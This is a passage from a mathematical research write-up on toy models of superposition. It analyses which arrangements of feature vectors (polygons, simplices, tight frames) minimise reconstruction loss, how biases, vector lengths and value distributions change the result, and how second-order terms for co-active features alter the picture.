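By the same calculation, a square saves 4 units of H compared with storing no features, a pentagon 4.76, a hexagon 5.13, a heptagon 5.25 and an octagon 5.23. Storing a seventh feature therefore lowers the loss slightly, and storing an eighth raises it slightly. The heptagon saves the most of any regular polygon, so it is a better solution than a larger polygon even when the network has eight or more equal and very rare features. A nonagon saves 5.13. The paper reports no regular nonagon among its solutions,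 but it searched only for polygons in which every neighbour within 90° interferes, and in a nonagon the bias silences the neighbours 80° away.

Elhage and colleagues remark in passing that models "will not embed 6 independent features as a hexagon". The fixed-charge version of the potential predicts this too, but the full version does not when features are rare enough. Elhage and colleagues do not say how rare their features were, so the features may have been active too often for a hexagon to be the best solution, or training may have stopped at a worse one. Neubauer and Assis seldom obtained a hexagon from a random start, even on data for which it was the best solution.

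### The sum is pairwise only while lengths and biases are separate variables

For fixed lengths and biases, the first-order loss is a sum of single-feature terms and pair terms. But training also optimizes the lengths and biases, and the best values for one feature depend on all of its neighbours. If we eliminate these variables to get an energy for the directions alone, that energy is no longer a sum of single-feature and pair terms.

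In the six-feature example, the best arrangement depends on the values at which the squared length and bias are frozen. At the pentagon's values, 1.370 and −0.282, the pentagon wins with H = 1.237 against the hexagon's 1.349. At the hexagon's values, 1.744 and −0.618, the pentagon has no interference, but its own errors raise its H to 1.535, and the hexagon wins with 0.867. Each choice defines a valid repulsion between points on a circle. No single pair force reproduces the bottom row of the comparison, because the force depends on the squared length and bias, which differ between the polygons.

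To isolate the role of the bias, we can consider the simpler case of an output whose feature vector has length 1 and overlaps by 0.5 with N others, and add its own error to the interference it receives.

| Neighbours with overlap 0.5 | Cost with zero bias | Best bias | Cost with best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.146 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.167 | −0.211 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.333 | −0.276 | 0.092 |

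With zero bias, the added loss is proportional to the number of neighbours, as a pairwise energy requires. With the best bias, the second neighbour adds only 0.022, less than half of what the first adds, and the third and fourth add about 0.011 each. For any set of overlaps, a neighbour adds less loss when others are already present, because the negative bias lowers the feature's own output only once, however many neighbours' interference it removes.

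This effect involves many features, but it doesn't require any two to be active on the same input. The neighbours are active on different inputs, and the output has to use the same bias for all of them. The effect therefore has a factor of p, like the pair energy, and does not shrink relative to it as features become rarer. The three-feature term has a factor of p² because it requires two features to be active at once.

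Lengths couple the features in a similar way. The overlap of features i and k is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so changing one feature's length rescales all of its overlaps. In the physical picture, each particle's charge and the range of its force depend on its surroundings. The Thomson problem remains a fair description if lengths and biases are held constant while the directions move, but not for comparing arrangements that would settle on different lengths and biases.

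### How the distribution of values changes the force

The cubic start of the pair energy depends on feature values being uniform between 0 and 1. For any other distribution, the energy is the average of max(gx + b, 0)² over the values x that an active feature takes. If x is always 1, this is

E = max(g + b, 0)²

which rises from the threshold as a square, because every input, and not only the largest ones, crosses the threshold at the same overlap. Exponentially distributed values remove the threshold altogether. For values with mean 1 the energy is 2g²·exp(−t/g) for every positive g. However negative the bias, some inputs are large enough to get past it, so only overlaps that are zero or negative cost nothing. The cutoff is thus a property of bounded feature values.

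When values are always 1, long enough vectors with a matching bias remove the first-order loss of any polygon. For a regular one with n ≥ 5 corners, the shortest vectors that do so have

l² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −l² cos(2π/n)

At this length the two nearest neighbours receive exactly zero before the ReLU, and all other inactive outputs receive negative numbers.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the same repair in two steps. They restrict feature values to 0 and 1, so that no active value is small, and ask only whether the right outputs are non-zero. The first step adds a negative bias that pushes the interference below zero. The second multiplies W by √α and b by α, which scales every output by α without changing which ones are zero. A hexagon of unit vectors with a bias of −0.5 gives 0.5 at the active output and 0 elsewhere. Scaling by α = 2 gives vectors of squared length 2 and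 a bias of −1. Neubauer and Assis found this hexagon to be best on their data, and it stayed best when they made features somewhat more common.

These polygons reconstruct uniformly distributed values poorly. With c = cos(2π/n), an active value x below c gives no output, and a value above c gives (x − c)/(1 − c), which is less than x by c(1 − x)/(1 − c). Averaging the squared error over x gives a loss of exactly c²/3 per feature. The loss is 0.032 for the pentagon, 0.083 for the hexagon and 0.167 for the octagon. As n grows, it approaches 1/3, the loss from dropping the feature.

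The two hexagons compare as follows, in loss per active feature:

| Hexagon | Values always 1 | Values uniform between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length 2, bias −1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Squared length 1.744, bias −0.618 | 0.145 | 0.048 |

The two entries in the bottom row differ by a factor of exactly three because of how the problem scales. Multiplying x and b by the same positive number multiplies every output by that number, so changing x is equivalent to changing the bias and rescaling the error. When the bias is optimal for uniform data, integrating over x by parts shows that the loss on uniform data is one third of the loss at x = 1. Dropping a feature gives a loss of 1 if its value is always 1 and 1/3 if its value is uniform, so the hexagon in that row removes 86% of the loss on both kinds of data. The polygon with squared length 2 removes all of the loss when values always equal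 1 and 75% when they are uniform.

The spread of feature values matters in much wider networks too. Guo and colleagues studied networks with thousands of features, many of them active at once, and derived a formula for the loss per feature when the network stores every feature:

L ≈ 2σ_v² · (np)²/(nm) · log(1/p)

Here σ_v² is the variance of an active feature's value, and np is the average number of active features. The result requires 1 ≪ np ≪ m ≪ n. In their derivation, the negative bias again suppresses interference, and longer vectors cancel the bias's effect on the average value. The remaining error on active features is proportional to how much their values vary. If the values do not vary, the leading term vanishes, but a smaller term without the logarithm remains because active features still interfere with one another. The one-active loss does not include this effect.

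## What theorems say about the lowest-energy arrangements

Unit feature vectors with zero biases have no first-order loss if no two of them have a positive dot product. At most 2m non-zero vectors in m dimensions can meet that condition.

### Up to 2m features

The limit is a standard lemma in coding theory, which Kundu and Rudra state in *Proof of a Geometric Lemma* (2007). The usual argument is by induction on m. On a line, two non-zero numbers have a negative product only if their signs differ, so at most two fit. In m dimensions, pick one of the vectors, v, and subtract from every other vector its component along v. The remainders lie in the m − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v, and the remainders u_i and u_j of v_i and v_j satisfy

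u_i·u_j = v_i·v_j − (v_i·v)(v_j·v)/‖v‖²

Both factors in the last product are zero or negative, so the product is zero or positive, and again no two remainders overlap positively. By induction, at most 2(m − 1) of the remainders are non-zero. A remainder is zero only if its vector points opposite to v. At most one vector can do this, because two such vectors would overlap positively. Adding this vector and v gives at most 2m vectors in total.

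Fuglede (2014), in *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix*, shows that vectors that meet the condition split in exactly one way into mutually perpendicular groups that cannot split further. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, use the related fact that when n lies between m + 1 and 2m, the space divides into n − m perpendicular subspaces, and a subspace of dimension d holds d + 1 of the vectors. At n = 2m these subspaces are m lines with two vectors each, so the only solution is antipodal pairs on perpendicular lines.

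If four unit vectors in a plane have at least 90° between neighbours, every angle must be exactly 90°, because the four angles add up to 360°. Three vectors can meet the same condition with different sets of angles, so the equilateral triangle ties with other arrangements at first order.

With 2m + 1 features, some pair must overlap positively, but the overlaps can still be small in a wide layer. For a fixed number of features beyond 2m, the largest overlap need only be of order 1/m.

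### An odd power in place of the ReLU

Theorems about many more than 2m features are easier to prove for a smoother activation, such as the odd power t^q in the network of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner. The improvement they measure, over a network that always outputs zero, is

improvement = 2·E[Σ_i x_i x′_i] − E[Σ_i x′_i²]

To first order in p, only inputs with one active feature contribute. If feature j is active with value x, output i is (A_ij x)^q, where A = WᵀW. The first term then gives 2A_jj^q x^(q+1), and the second gives Σ_i A_ij^(2q) x^(2q). Let μ_k be the average of x^k over an active feature's values. Averaging over x and summing over j gives

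improvement ≈ p [2μ_{q+1} Σ_i A_ii^q − μ_{2q} Σ_{i,j} A_ij^(2q)]

Setting A = cB with c^q = μ_{q+1}/μ_{2q} turns this into p·(μ_{q+1}²/μ_{2q})·F(B), where

F(B) = 2 Σ_i B_ii^q − Σ_{i,j} B_ij^(2q)

The matrix B can be any matrix of overlaps between n vectors in m dimensions, or equivalently any n × n positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most m. The distribution of feature values affects only the scale factors, so it doesn't change the best arrangement, although it does in the ReLU model with a bias.

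Separating the diagonal gives F(B) = Σ_i [1 − (1 − B_ii^q)²] − Σ_{i≠j} B_ij^(2q). The two sums are the linear model's feature benefit and interference, with every matrix entry raised to the power q. A perfectly stored feature that overlaps with nothing adds 1, so F is the equivalent number of such features.

The upper bound on F comes from a tensor product. The q-fold tensor product of a vector v with itself lists all m^q products of q entries of v, with repetition allowed, where m is the number of entries in v. The inner product of the lists for two vectors v and w is (v·w)^q. The matrix with entries B_ij^q therefore contains the inner products of n vectors in m^q dimensions, so its rank is at most m^q. F is the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of this matrix. Each non-zero eigenvalue contributes at most 1, so F is at most m^q. Setting q = 1 gives the linear model's limit of m features.

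This bound matches the growth rate p·m^q that their theorem gives when p is below about m^(−q). Above that threshold, the theorem places the best improvement between constant multiples of m·p^(1/q) and p·m^q. If the feature values also have a strongly log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution, the improvement is at most a constant times m, whatever function decodes the hidden layer, because m numbers can carry only a limited amount of information about x.

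For the lower bound, the proof needs m^q unit vectors whose overlaps are all at most a constant divided by √m. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct these vectors from polynomials over finite fields and bound the overlaps with a theorem of Weil on character sums. The overlaps are close to the smallest possible, because the Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues review, implies that the largest absolute overlap among n unit vectors is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), or about 1/√m here. Each output then receives interference from m^q other features, each contributing at most a constant times m^(−q), so the total does not grow with m.

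Their simulations, with q = 3, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, agree with the theorem at small p. At larger p, the curves do not show whether the improvement follows the lower bound's p^(1/3). The simulations also have too few hidden dimensions to test the construction. For q = 3, the construction guarantees overlaps below 4/√m when m is a power of two. Overlaps between unit vectors never exceed 1 in absolute value, so this guarantee is informative only when m exceeds 16.

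Their open questions include the true growth rate above the threshold, how to understand F more tightly, and whether gradient descent finds solutions as structured as their construction, which they think is unlikely.

### Frame energies

Known results on the frame energy, a classical quantity, answer much of the question about F. For unit vectors u_i, the frame energy with exponent s is the average of |u_i·u_j|^s over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. As in the linear model, the sign of an overlap does not affect the energy.

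Let a_i = B_ii^q be the strength with which the network stores feature i, and let T be the sum of the strengths. Then F = 2T − T²E, where E is the frame energy with exponent 2q, weighted by the strengths. For a given E, F is largest at T = 1/E, where it equals 1/E. Maximising F therefore means minimising a frame energy with an even exponent.

The minimisers for even exponents are well understood. Bilyk, Glazyrin and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal measures for p-frame energies on spheres*, review the results. For s = 2, the minimisers among n ≥ m unit vectors are the tight frames, meaning sets for which Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For s = 2k they are the projective k-designs, sets of vectors over which every polynomial with only even-degree terms, up to degree 2k, has the same average as over the whole sphere. Covering the sphere evenly also minimises the energy at every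 even exponent, so the minimum equals the average of (u·e)^(2q) over the sphere, where e is any fixed unit vector. This gives an exact maximum:

max F = m(m + 2)⋯(m + 2q − 2) / (1·3·5⋯(2q − 1))

Some set of n weighted directions reaches the maximum whenever n is at least the number of monomials of degree 2q in m variables, which is 5,005 for m = 10 and q = 3. For q = 3 the maximum is m(m + 2)(m + 4)/15, which is 112 for m = 10 and 323 for m = 15. For the same two values of m, the tensor bound gives 1,000 and 3,375, and perpendicular features give 10 and 15.

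In a plane with q = 3, the maximum is 3.2. Four vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° reach it, because the sixth powers of each vector's cosines with all four vectors, itself included, add up to 1.25, and 4/1.25 = 3.2. A regular pentagon also reaches 3.2, so adding a fifth feature does not increase the value, and more than one arrangement attains the maximum.

A near-optimal solution does not need special structure. If 6,000 features point in random directions in 10 dimensions and all have the same, optimally chosen length, F is about 110, or 98% of the maximum. First-order interference depends on the average of the overlaps' sixth powers, and random directions keep that average low even though a few overlaps are large. Gradient descent could therefore come close to the optimum in the very sparse limit without finding anything like the finite-field construction.

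With 6,000 equally strong features and F = 110, each active feature's own output is only about 2% of what it would be if the feature were stored perfectly. The network gains a little on each feature, and the total improvement equals the gain from storing 110 features perfectly.

Frame energies behave differently when the exponent is not an even integer. Bilyk and colleagues prove that for exponents between 0 and 2, placing equal numbers of vectors along the axes of an orthonormal basis is optimal. In three dimensions, the six diagonals of an icosahedron are optimal for exponents between 2 and 4, and if n is a multiple of six, the best arrangement repeats them. Bilyk and colleagues also conjecture that for every exponent other than an even integer, the best distribution concentrates on finitely many points. An odd power q gives an even exponent 2q, the case with the most ties.

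The ReLU energy with zero bias replaces g² in the s = 2 energy with max(g, 0)², which is enough to cause clustering. Averaged over all ordered pairs, max(g, 0)² is 0.25 for vectors spread evenly around a circle, but 0.238 for equal numbers of vectors at the five corners of a pentagon. *Energy on spheres and discreteness of minimizing measures* (Bilyk, Glazyrin and colleagues, 2019) shows that for a continuous potential, either an even spread is optimal or every optimal distribution leaves part of the sphere empty. The second case applies to the ReLU energy on a circle.

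The effect already appears with ten unit vectors. The sum of max(g, 0)² over ordered pairs of different vectors is 15 for a regular decagon and 13.8 for a pentagon with two vectors at each corner. A network that could adjust the vectors' lengths would not settle on either arrangement, because dropping all ten features gives a loss of only 10 on the same scale. The example therefore applies only to the fixed-charge picture.

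### Universal optimality

Some arrangements of points have the lowest energy under a very wide range of repulsive forces. Cohn and Kumar call a set of points on a sphere universally optimal if no set of the same size has lower energy under any completely monotonic potential. Such a potential is a function f(r) of the squared distance r whose derivatives alternate in sign: f is never negative, f′ never positive, f″ never negative, and so on. All inverse powers of the distance qualify, including Thomson's potential.

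By their main theorem, a set with k different overlaps between distinct points is universally optimal if every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 has the same average over the set as over the sphere. Sets that meet this condition include regular polygons on a circle, simplices (m + 1 points at equal distances), cross-polytopes (the 2m points of m perpendicular antipodal pairs), the icosahedron and several exceptional sets, such as 240 points in 8 dimensions and 196,560 points in 24.

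Most numbers of points have no universal optimum. Cohn and Kumar prove that in m dimensions, none has more than m + 1 and fewer than 2m points. In three dimensions, the only universal optima have 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 points. Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008) searched for more by computer in *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, using at least 1,000 random starts in each of 812 cases with up to 64 points. They found only two new candidates, one with 40 points in 10 dimensions and one with 64 points in 14 dimensions.

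The ReLU pair energy does not meet the condition that the potential be completely monotonic in r. For unit vectors r = 2 − 2g, so the condition holds exactly when all the potential's derivatives with respect to g are nonnegative. A function with this property is analytic. The pair energy is not, because it is zero over a range of overlaps and positive elsewhere. Even above the threshold t = −b, where the energy is (g − t)³/(3g), the first three derivatives are positive but the fourth is −8t³/g⁵, which is negative. With zero bias the energy is g²/3 for positive g, and its second derivative jumps at g = 0.

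Cohn and Kumar note that for a set with k different overlaps, only the signs of the derivatives up to order 2k need checking, or up to order 2k − 1 if the set contains the opposite of each of its points. Simplices need two derivatives and cross-polytopes three, so the ReLU energy has the right signs for both if we ignore its jumps. But neither arrangement has any interference at zero bias, so the theorem adds nothing to the 2m bound. Every other set on their list needs at least four derivatives.

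So proving which arrangement is best under the ReLU energy takes a separate argument for each number of features. For five unit vectors in a plane with zero biases, the regular pentagon is best. The squared overlaps of its five neighbouring pairs add up to 5·cos² 72° = 0.477. Any arrangement with an angle below 45° between neighbours has more than 0.5 from that pair alone. If all the angles are at least 45°, only neighbours can interfere, and a pair's energy is a convex function of the angle between its vectors, so equal angles are best.

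The icosahedron shows how the guarantee can fail. With zero biases, the sum of max(g, 0)² over ordered pairs of its twelve unit vectors is 12, because each vector has five neighbours at an overlap of 1/√5. An octahedron with two vectors at each corner also has a sum of 12, because each vector coincides with one other, though its Coulomb energy would be infinite. With a negative bias of b = −0.1, the two arrangements are no longer tied, and the interference per feature is 0.156 for the icosahedron and 0.243 for the doubled octahedron. Cohn and Kumar found a more extreme case with the decreasing, convex potential f(r) = r³ − 48r + 128, for which the icosahedron is not even a local minimum and the best arrangement puts three points at each corner of a tetrahedron.

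### Shapes from full capacity

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain the shapes without a pair energy. Their starting point is a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2. The sum of all D_i cannot exceed m. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and found that the sum was close to m throughout. They call this capacity saturation, and their theorem assumes it.

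The theorem concerns the m×m matrix WWᵀ, called the frame operator. Renumbering the features changes WᵀW but not WWᵀ. If the D_i sum to exactly m, every feature vector is an eigenvector of WWᵀ.

The proof compares D_i with a second quantity that sums to m over all features when the feature vectors span the hidden layer. For each feature, let ⟨λ⟩ be the average eigenvalue of WWᵀ and ⟨1/λ⟩ the average reciprocal, both weighted by the fraction of ‖W_i‖² in each eigenspace. Then D_i = ‖W_i‖²/⟨λ⟩, and the second quantity is ‖W_i‖²⟨1/λ⟩. Since ⟨λ⟩⟨1/λ⟩ ≥ 1, D_i is at most the second quantity, with equality only if the feature vector lies in a single eigenspace. The D_i therefore sum to at most m, and their sum equals m only if equality holds for every feature.

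The features therefore split into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame in its own subspace. In the paper's example of five features in three dimensions, rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, with eigenvalue 3/2, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis, with eigenvalue 2. Within a group, D_i is the squared length of feature i's vector divided by the group's eigenvalue.

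An earlier paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022), similarly found that matrices that use all the available dimensions consist of perpendicular blocks, and that features often receive either a whole dimension or none, depending on their importance.

This account treats all features at once and does not require them to be rare, but it takes saturation from experiment instead of deriving it from the loss. The sweep also does not test the rare-feature limit, because with 1,024 features and a sparsity of at most 0.99, inputs have at least ten active features on average. The saturation was slightly weaker at the highest sparsities, where some features spread over several eigenspaces.

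Capacity also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Reversing a feature vector changes neither D_i nor WWᵀ. Three unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° form a tight frame, and so do three at 0°, 60° and 120°, with D_i = 2/3 for every vector in both. The first arrangement, a triangle, has no first-order loss at zero bias. In the second, two pairs overlap by 0.5, which adds 1/3 to the coefficient of p, as much as dropping a feature would. The triangle has the lower energy only if the energy depends on the sign of the overlap, as it does with a ReLU.

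Conversely, zero first-order loss does not require full capacity. Three unit vectors separated by 90°, 135° and 135° do not interfere, but their capacities D_i are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, for a total of 1.83 out of a possible 2. Of the zero-loss arrangements of three unit vectors in a plane, only the equilateral triangle and an antipodal pair with a perpendicular third vector reach 2. If trained networks settle on one of these two, the pair energy alone cannot explain why.

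The two accounts differ more clearly for eight features in three dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that capacity cannot distinguish a cube from a square antiprism, since D_i is 3/8 for both. The pair energy does distinguish them. With unit vectors and zero biases, the sum of max(g, 0)² over ordered pairs is 2.67 for the cube and 2.08 for an antiprism of the same height. Making the antiprism slightly flatter lowers the sum to 2.04. The flatter antiprism is not exactly a tight frame, but its D_i still add up to 2.99, close to the maximum of m = 3. A measured sum that close to m could therefore come from a network that minimises a pair energy and only approximately saturates its capacity.

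## What changes when two or more features are active

The first-order loss treats each active feature as if it were alone. The term of order p² corrects for inputs on which two features are active. Elhage and colleagues did not write out this term or any later ones. They noted only that interferences compound when several features are active, and that active features receive interference too. The p² term ranks the arrangements that tie at first order and shows where the sum over pairs stops being accurate.

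### The second-order term

When no bias is positive, the coefficient of p² for a pair of features i and j is D_ij = ℓ_ij − ℓ_i − ℓ_j, the loss with both active minus the losses with each active alone. D_ij is the sum of the contributions from each output. Below, angle brackets mean an average over the values of the active features, and E(g, b) and R(w, b) are still the pair energy and a feature's own error.

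At output i, which should equal x_i, feature j changes the loss by

M_ij = ⟨(x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + g_ij x_j + b_i))²⟩ − R(‖W_i‖², b_i) − E(g_ij, b_i)

The last term corrects the first-order sum, which counts an error at output i every time feature j appears, as if feature i were always inactive. When feature i is active, that error must be replaced with the true one. M_ij + M_ji measures how much the two active features interfere with each other.

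Every other output k should be zero, and its loss changes by the three-feature term

T_k,ij = ⟨max(g_ki x_i + g_kj x_j + b_k, 0)²⟩ − E(g_ki, b_k) − E(g_kj, b_k)

To second order, the loss is therefore the first-order loss plus

p² Σ_{i<j} [M_ij + M_ji + Σ_{k≠i,j} T_k,ij]

The three-feature term depends on two overlaps at once, so no sum over pairs of features can reproduce it.

### Damage between two active features

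With unit vectors, zero biases and values uniform between 0 and 1, output i is x_i + g·x_j when features i and j are both active and their overlap g is positive. This is too large by g·x_j. The error would be the same if feature i were inactive, and the first-order loss already includes it. A positive overlap therefore adds no further loss, and M_ij is zero.

A negative overlap −c behaves differently. When only one of the two features is active, the ReLU hides the disturbance. When both are active, output i is max(x_i − c·x_j, 0), which falls short of x_i by c·x_j or by the whole of x_i, whichever is smaller. Averaging the square of that shortfall over x_i gives (c·x_j)² − ⅔(c·x_j)³, and averaging over x_j gives c²/3 − c³/6. Both outputs suffer, so the pair adds

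p² · (2c² − c³)/3

Negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active, but it adds a little when both are. A positive overlap of size c adds 2pc²/3 to the expected loss, and a negative overlap of the same size adds p(1 − c/2) times as much. For c = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the negative overlap adds less than 1% of the loss that the positive one does.

For an antipodal pair c = 1, and the pair adds p²/3 to the loss. *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) derives the loss for two features in one dimension without biases, including the case where both are active. That loss has two kinds of minimum. In one, the vectors point in opposite directions and each has squared length (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). In the other, they point in the same direction and each has squared length ½. The opposite vectors have the lower loss when p is below 0.582.

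The second-order formula comes close to this. It gives a loss of p²/3 for the opposite unit vectors, while the identical vectors have a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4, so the two are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.571. Guo and colleagues' expressions for adding one feature opposite an existing one also give 4/7 for their data, where values are uniform between 0 and 2.

The loss from interference depends on how feature values vary. When features are either present or absent, an antipodal pair adds 2p² to the expected loss and dropping one of its two features adds p, as Edmonds (2024) also finds in *Random Superposition*. With uniform values, the pair adds p²/3 and dropping a feature adds p/3. The pair's loss relative to dropping a feature is therefore twice as large when values never vary, because the larger of the two features is partly preserved when they do.

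### Two active features and an inactive third

With zero bias, the three-feature term depends on the signs of the two overlaps at output k.

If both are positive, the disturbances add. The square of g_ki x_i + g_kj x_j contains the cross term 2g_ki g_kj x_i x_j, and since each value averages ½,

T_k,ij = g_ki g_kj / 2

In the unit pentagon, either neighbour alone causes a loss of 0.032 at an output. Both together cause 0.111, not 0.064.

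If both are negative, the output stays at zero and so does the term. If one overlap is a > 0 and the other is −c, the second feature cancels part of the disturbance from the first, and the loss falls:

- T = −ac/2 + c²/3 − c³/(12a) if c ≤ a
- T = −a²/3 + a³/(12c) if c ≥ a

When the sizes are equal, this is −a²/4, which removes three quarters of the a²/3 that the first feature causes on its own.

One formula covers every case, including non-zero biases. Write z₊ for max(z, 0). Then for overlaps g and h of either sign

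⟨max(gx + hy + b, 0)²⟩ = [(g + h + b)₊⁴ − (g + b)₊⁴ − (h + b)₊⁴ + b₊⁴] / (12gh)

The fourth powers appear because the error is squared, and averaging over each of the two uniform feature values raises the power by one. With a bias of −0.3, two features that each overlap output k by 0.3 cause no loss there when active alone, but an average loss of 0.0075 when active together. The first-order loss omits this effect because the pair energy is zero for both overlaps.

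The product g_ki g_kj/2 arises because feature values are positive on average. Such cross terms cancel exactly in the model of *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where values average zero and are uncorrelated, the readout is linear, and only errors on active features count. The interference is then a sum over pairs, each weighted by the probability that both features are active, for any number of active features. The toy model has positive values and a ReLU, and either one is enough to break this result.

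### Three features in two dimensions

Every arrangement of three unit vectors in a plane has zero first-order loss if all the angles between them are at least 90°. If the biases are also zero, the three-feature terms are zero, and the p² coefficient is the sum of (2c² − c³)/3 over the three pairs, where c is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This formula assumes that active features take independent values uniform on [0, 1]. If every active feature has the value 1, each pair adds 2c² instead.

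| Angles between neighbours | Coefficient of p², uniform values | Coefficient of p², values always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 180°, 90°, 90° (antipodal pair and a separate direction) | 0.333 | 2 |
| 150°, 105°, 105° | 0.361 | 1.77 |
| 120°, 120°, 120° (equilateral triangle) | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 135°, 135°, 90° | 0.431 | 2 |

For uniform values, the antipodal pair with a separate third direction has the lowest loss, p²/3. The triangle's loss is 3p²/8, because each of its three pairs has c = ½ and contributes p²/8. When values are always 1, the triangle has the lower loss. For exponentially distributed values, the triangle's loss is a third higher than the antipodal arrangement's, compared with an eighth higher for uniform values.

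The ranking could in principle change if the lengths and biases were free to adjust. Suppose a squared length moves from 1 to 1 + δ and a bias from 0 to a small negative b. The feature's own error becomes (δ² + 3δb + 3b²)/3 to leading order, which is positive unless δ and b are both zero. The change therefore adds p times a quadratic in δ and b to the loss, and it can lower the loss only by p² times something proportional to δ or b. The best change is then of order p, and the net reduction in loss is of order p³. A positive bias lowers the loss even less, because it also adds b² to the error on inputs with no active feature.

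In Gerraty's solution, the best squared length of an antipodal pair is about 1 + p/8, which lowers the loss by about p³/96. Longer vectors lower the triangle's loss by more, about 0.118p³, but inputs with all three features active add p³/8, so these two effects nearly cancel. For rare features, the p²/24 gap between the arrangements remains.

At p = 0.01, that gap is about 0.000004, or one eight-hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature. The triangle is also a local minimum, though a shallow one. Angles of 124°, 118° and 118° give a loss of 0.37507p², compared with 0.375p² for the triangle. Gradient descent that starts near a triangle has almost no slope to follow towards the better arrangement.

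For three features in two dimensions, the triangle is not optimal when features are rare and their values are uniform. Elhage and colleagues, who used uniform values, called it optimal without computing its loss. Their theoretical diagram compares solutions that drop a feature with solutions that use an antipodal pair, but it omits the triangle, which puts all three features in joint superposition.

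They make the same claim for m + 1 features in m dimensions, where they expect a regular simplex. All the overlaps in a simplex of d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are −1/d, and adding up its pairs gives a p² coefficient of

1/3 + (d − 1)/(6d²)

For the data in the paper, the interference coefficient of a simplex is 1/3 for an antipodal pair (d = 1), 3/8 for a triangle and 0.370 for a tetrahedron, and it falls back towards 1/3 as d grows. The triangle therefore has the highest coefficient, and no simplex has a lower one than the antipodal pair. If feature values are always 1, the coefficient is 1 + 1/d, so the largest simplex that fits is best. The claim that larger simplices are better therefore holds for features that are simply on or off, but not for the paper's data.

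Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result with the same two-part structure for on-or-off features. They give a condition under which some choice of biases lets the network identify every set of up to r active features. For each feature, the sum of its r largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its r − 1 largest negative overlaps must be less than its squared length. The sum includes r positive overlaps because up to r other features can be active when the feature is inactive. It includes only r − 1 negative overlaps because they do harm only when the feature is itself active, which leaves at most r − 1 others. With r = 2, the triangle meets the condition, since 0.5 is less than 1. An antipodal pair does not, since its one negative overlap is as large as the squared length.

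### When the sum over pairs is accurate

Suppose N other features all have the same positive overlap g with output k, and the bias is zero. When feature k is inactive, the average loss at output k is exactly

g² [Np/3 + N(N − 1)p²/4]

The first part is the sum over pairs, and the second is the three-feature terms. The ratio of the second to the first is ¾(N − 1)p, where N is the number of interfering neighbours. The sum over pairs is within about 10% of the total as long as (N − 1)p is below 0.13. At p = 0.01, the three-feature terms add less than 1% with two interfering neighbours, but with 399 they add about three times as much as the pairs do.

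Therefore, p times the number of features that interfere with a given output must be small. This product is the average number of interfering features active at once. In a dense packing, where every feature overlaps with every other, it becomes np.

Overlaps of mixed sign relax the condition if biases are zero. If each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the total disturbance at an inactive output is symmetric around zero, so the ReLU keeps half of its mean square. The cross terms in that mean square average to zero. Averaged over the signs, the loss on inactive features therefore equals the sum over pairs exactly, for any p.

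A negative bias breaks this balance. Suppose 200 features overlap an output by 0.1 each and its bias is −0.25. One or two active features can't overcome the bias, so the first-order and second-order interference are both zero. But at p = 0.01, three or more of the 200 are active on about a third of inputs, and the interference loss comes from those inputs. Networks that pack in many features learn negative biases, so this is the case that matters for them.

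Even when N is small, the first-order loss can be a poor guide to the total loss, because a good choice of lengths and biases makes the first-order loss small. The table gives the coefficients for one example, the pentagon (five features in a plane), first with unit vectors and zero biases, then with the lengths and bias that minimise the one-active loss in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

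| | Unit length, zero bias | Squared length 1.37, bias −0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of p | 0.318 | 0.079 |
| Damage between active features, negative overlaps | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Damage between active features, positive overlaps | 0 | 0.24 |
| Three-feature terms | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Coefficient of p² | 0.96 | 2.14 |

The second-order term is 3p times the first-order loss for the unit pentagon and 27p times for the adjusted pentagon, or 27% at p = 0.01. The adjustment suppresses interference at inactive outputs, but it doesn't help when two active features have a large negative overlap. The bias makes that error worse by lowering outputs that are already too low. The three-feature terms also change sign. With zero bias, the cancellations outweigh the additions. A negative bias leaves little interference to cancel, while two neighbours active together easily produce enough to overcome the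 bias.

Second-order terms can change the loss substantially without changing the ranking of arrangements. At p = 0.05, the second-order estimate for the adjusted pentagon is 0.009, more than twice its first-order loss of 0.004. This is still lower than the roughly 0.018 for two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped. Rankings based on smaller first-order differences, such as the hexagon's lead over the pentagon with six features, stop holding at smaller p.

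The same competition occurs in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's network, which uses an odd power t^q in place of the ReLU. Their proof bounds the average of an output's 2q-th power when the network stores k features with small overlaps. It uses Rosenthal's inequality, which bounds a high moment of a sum of independent terms by the larger of two quantities. The first is proportional to p and comes from inputs with one active feature. The second is proportional to p^q(1 + k/m)^q and comes from many small disturbances adding up. When p is below about m^(−q), the first is larger even with m^q stored features. Above that threshold, their construction stores only about m·p^(1/q − 1) features, the number at which the two quantities are equal.

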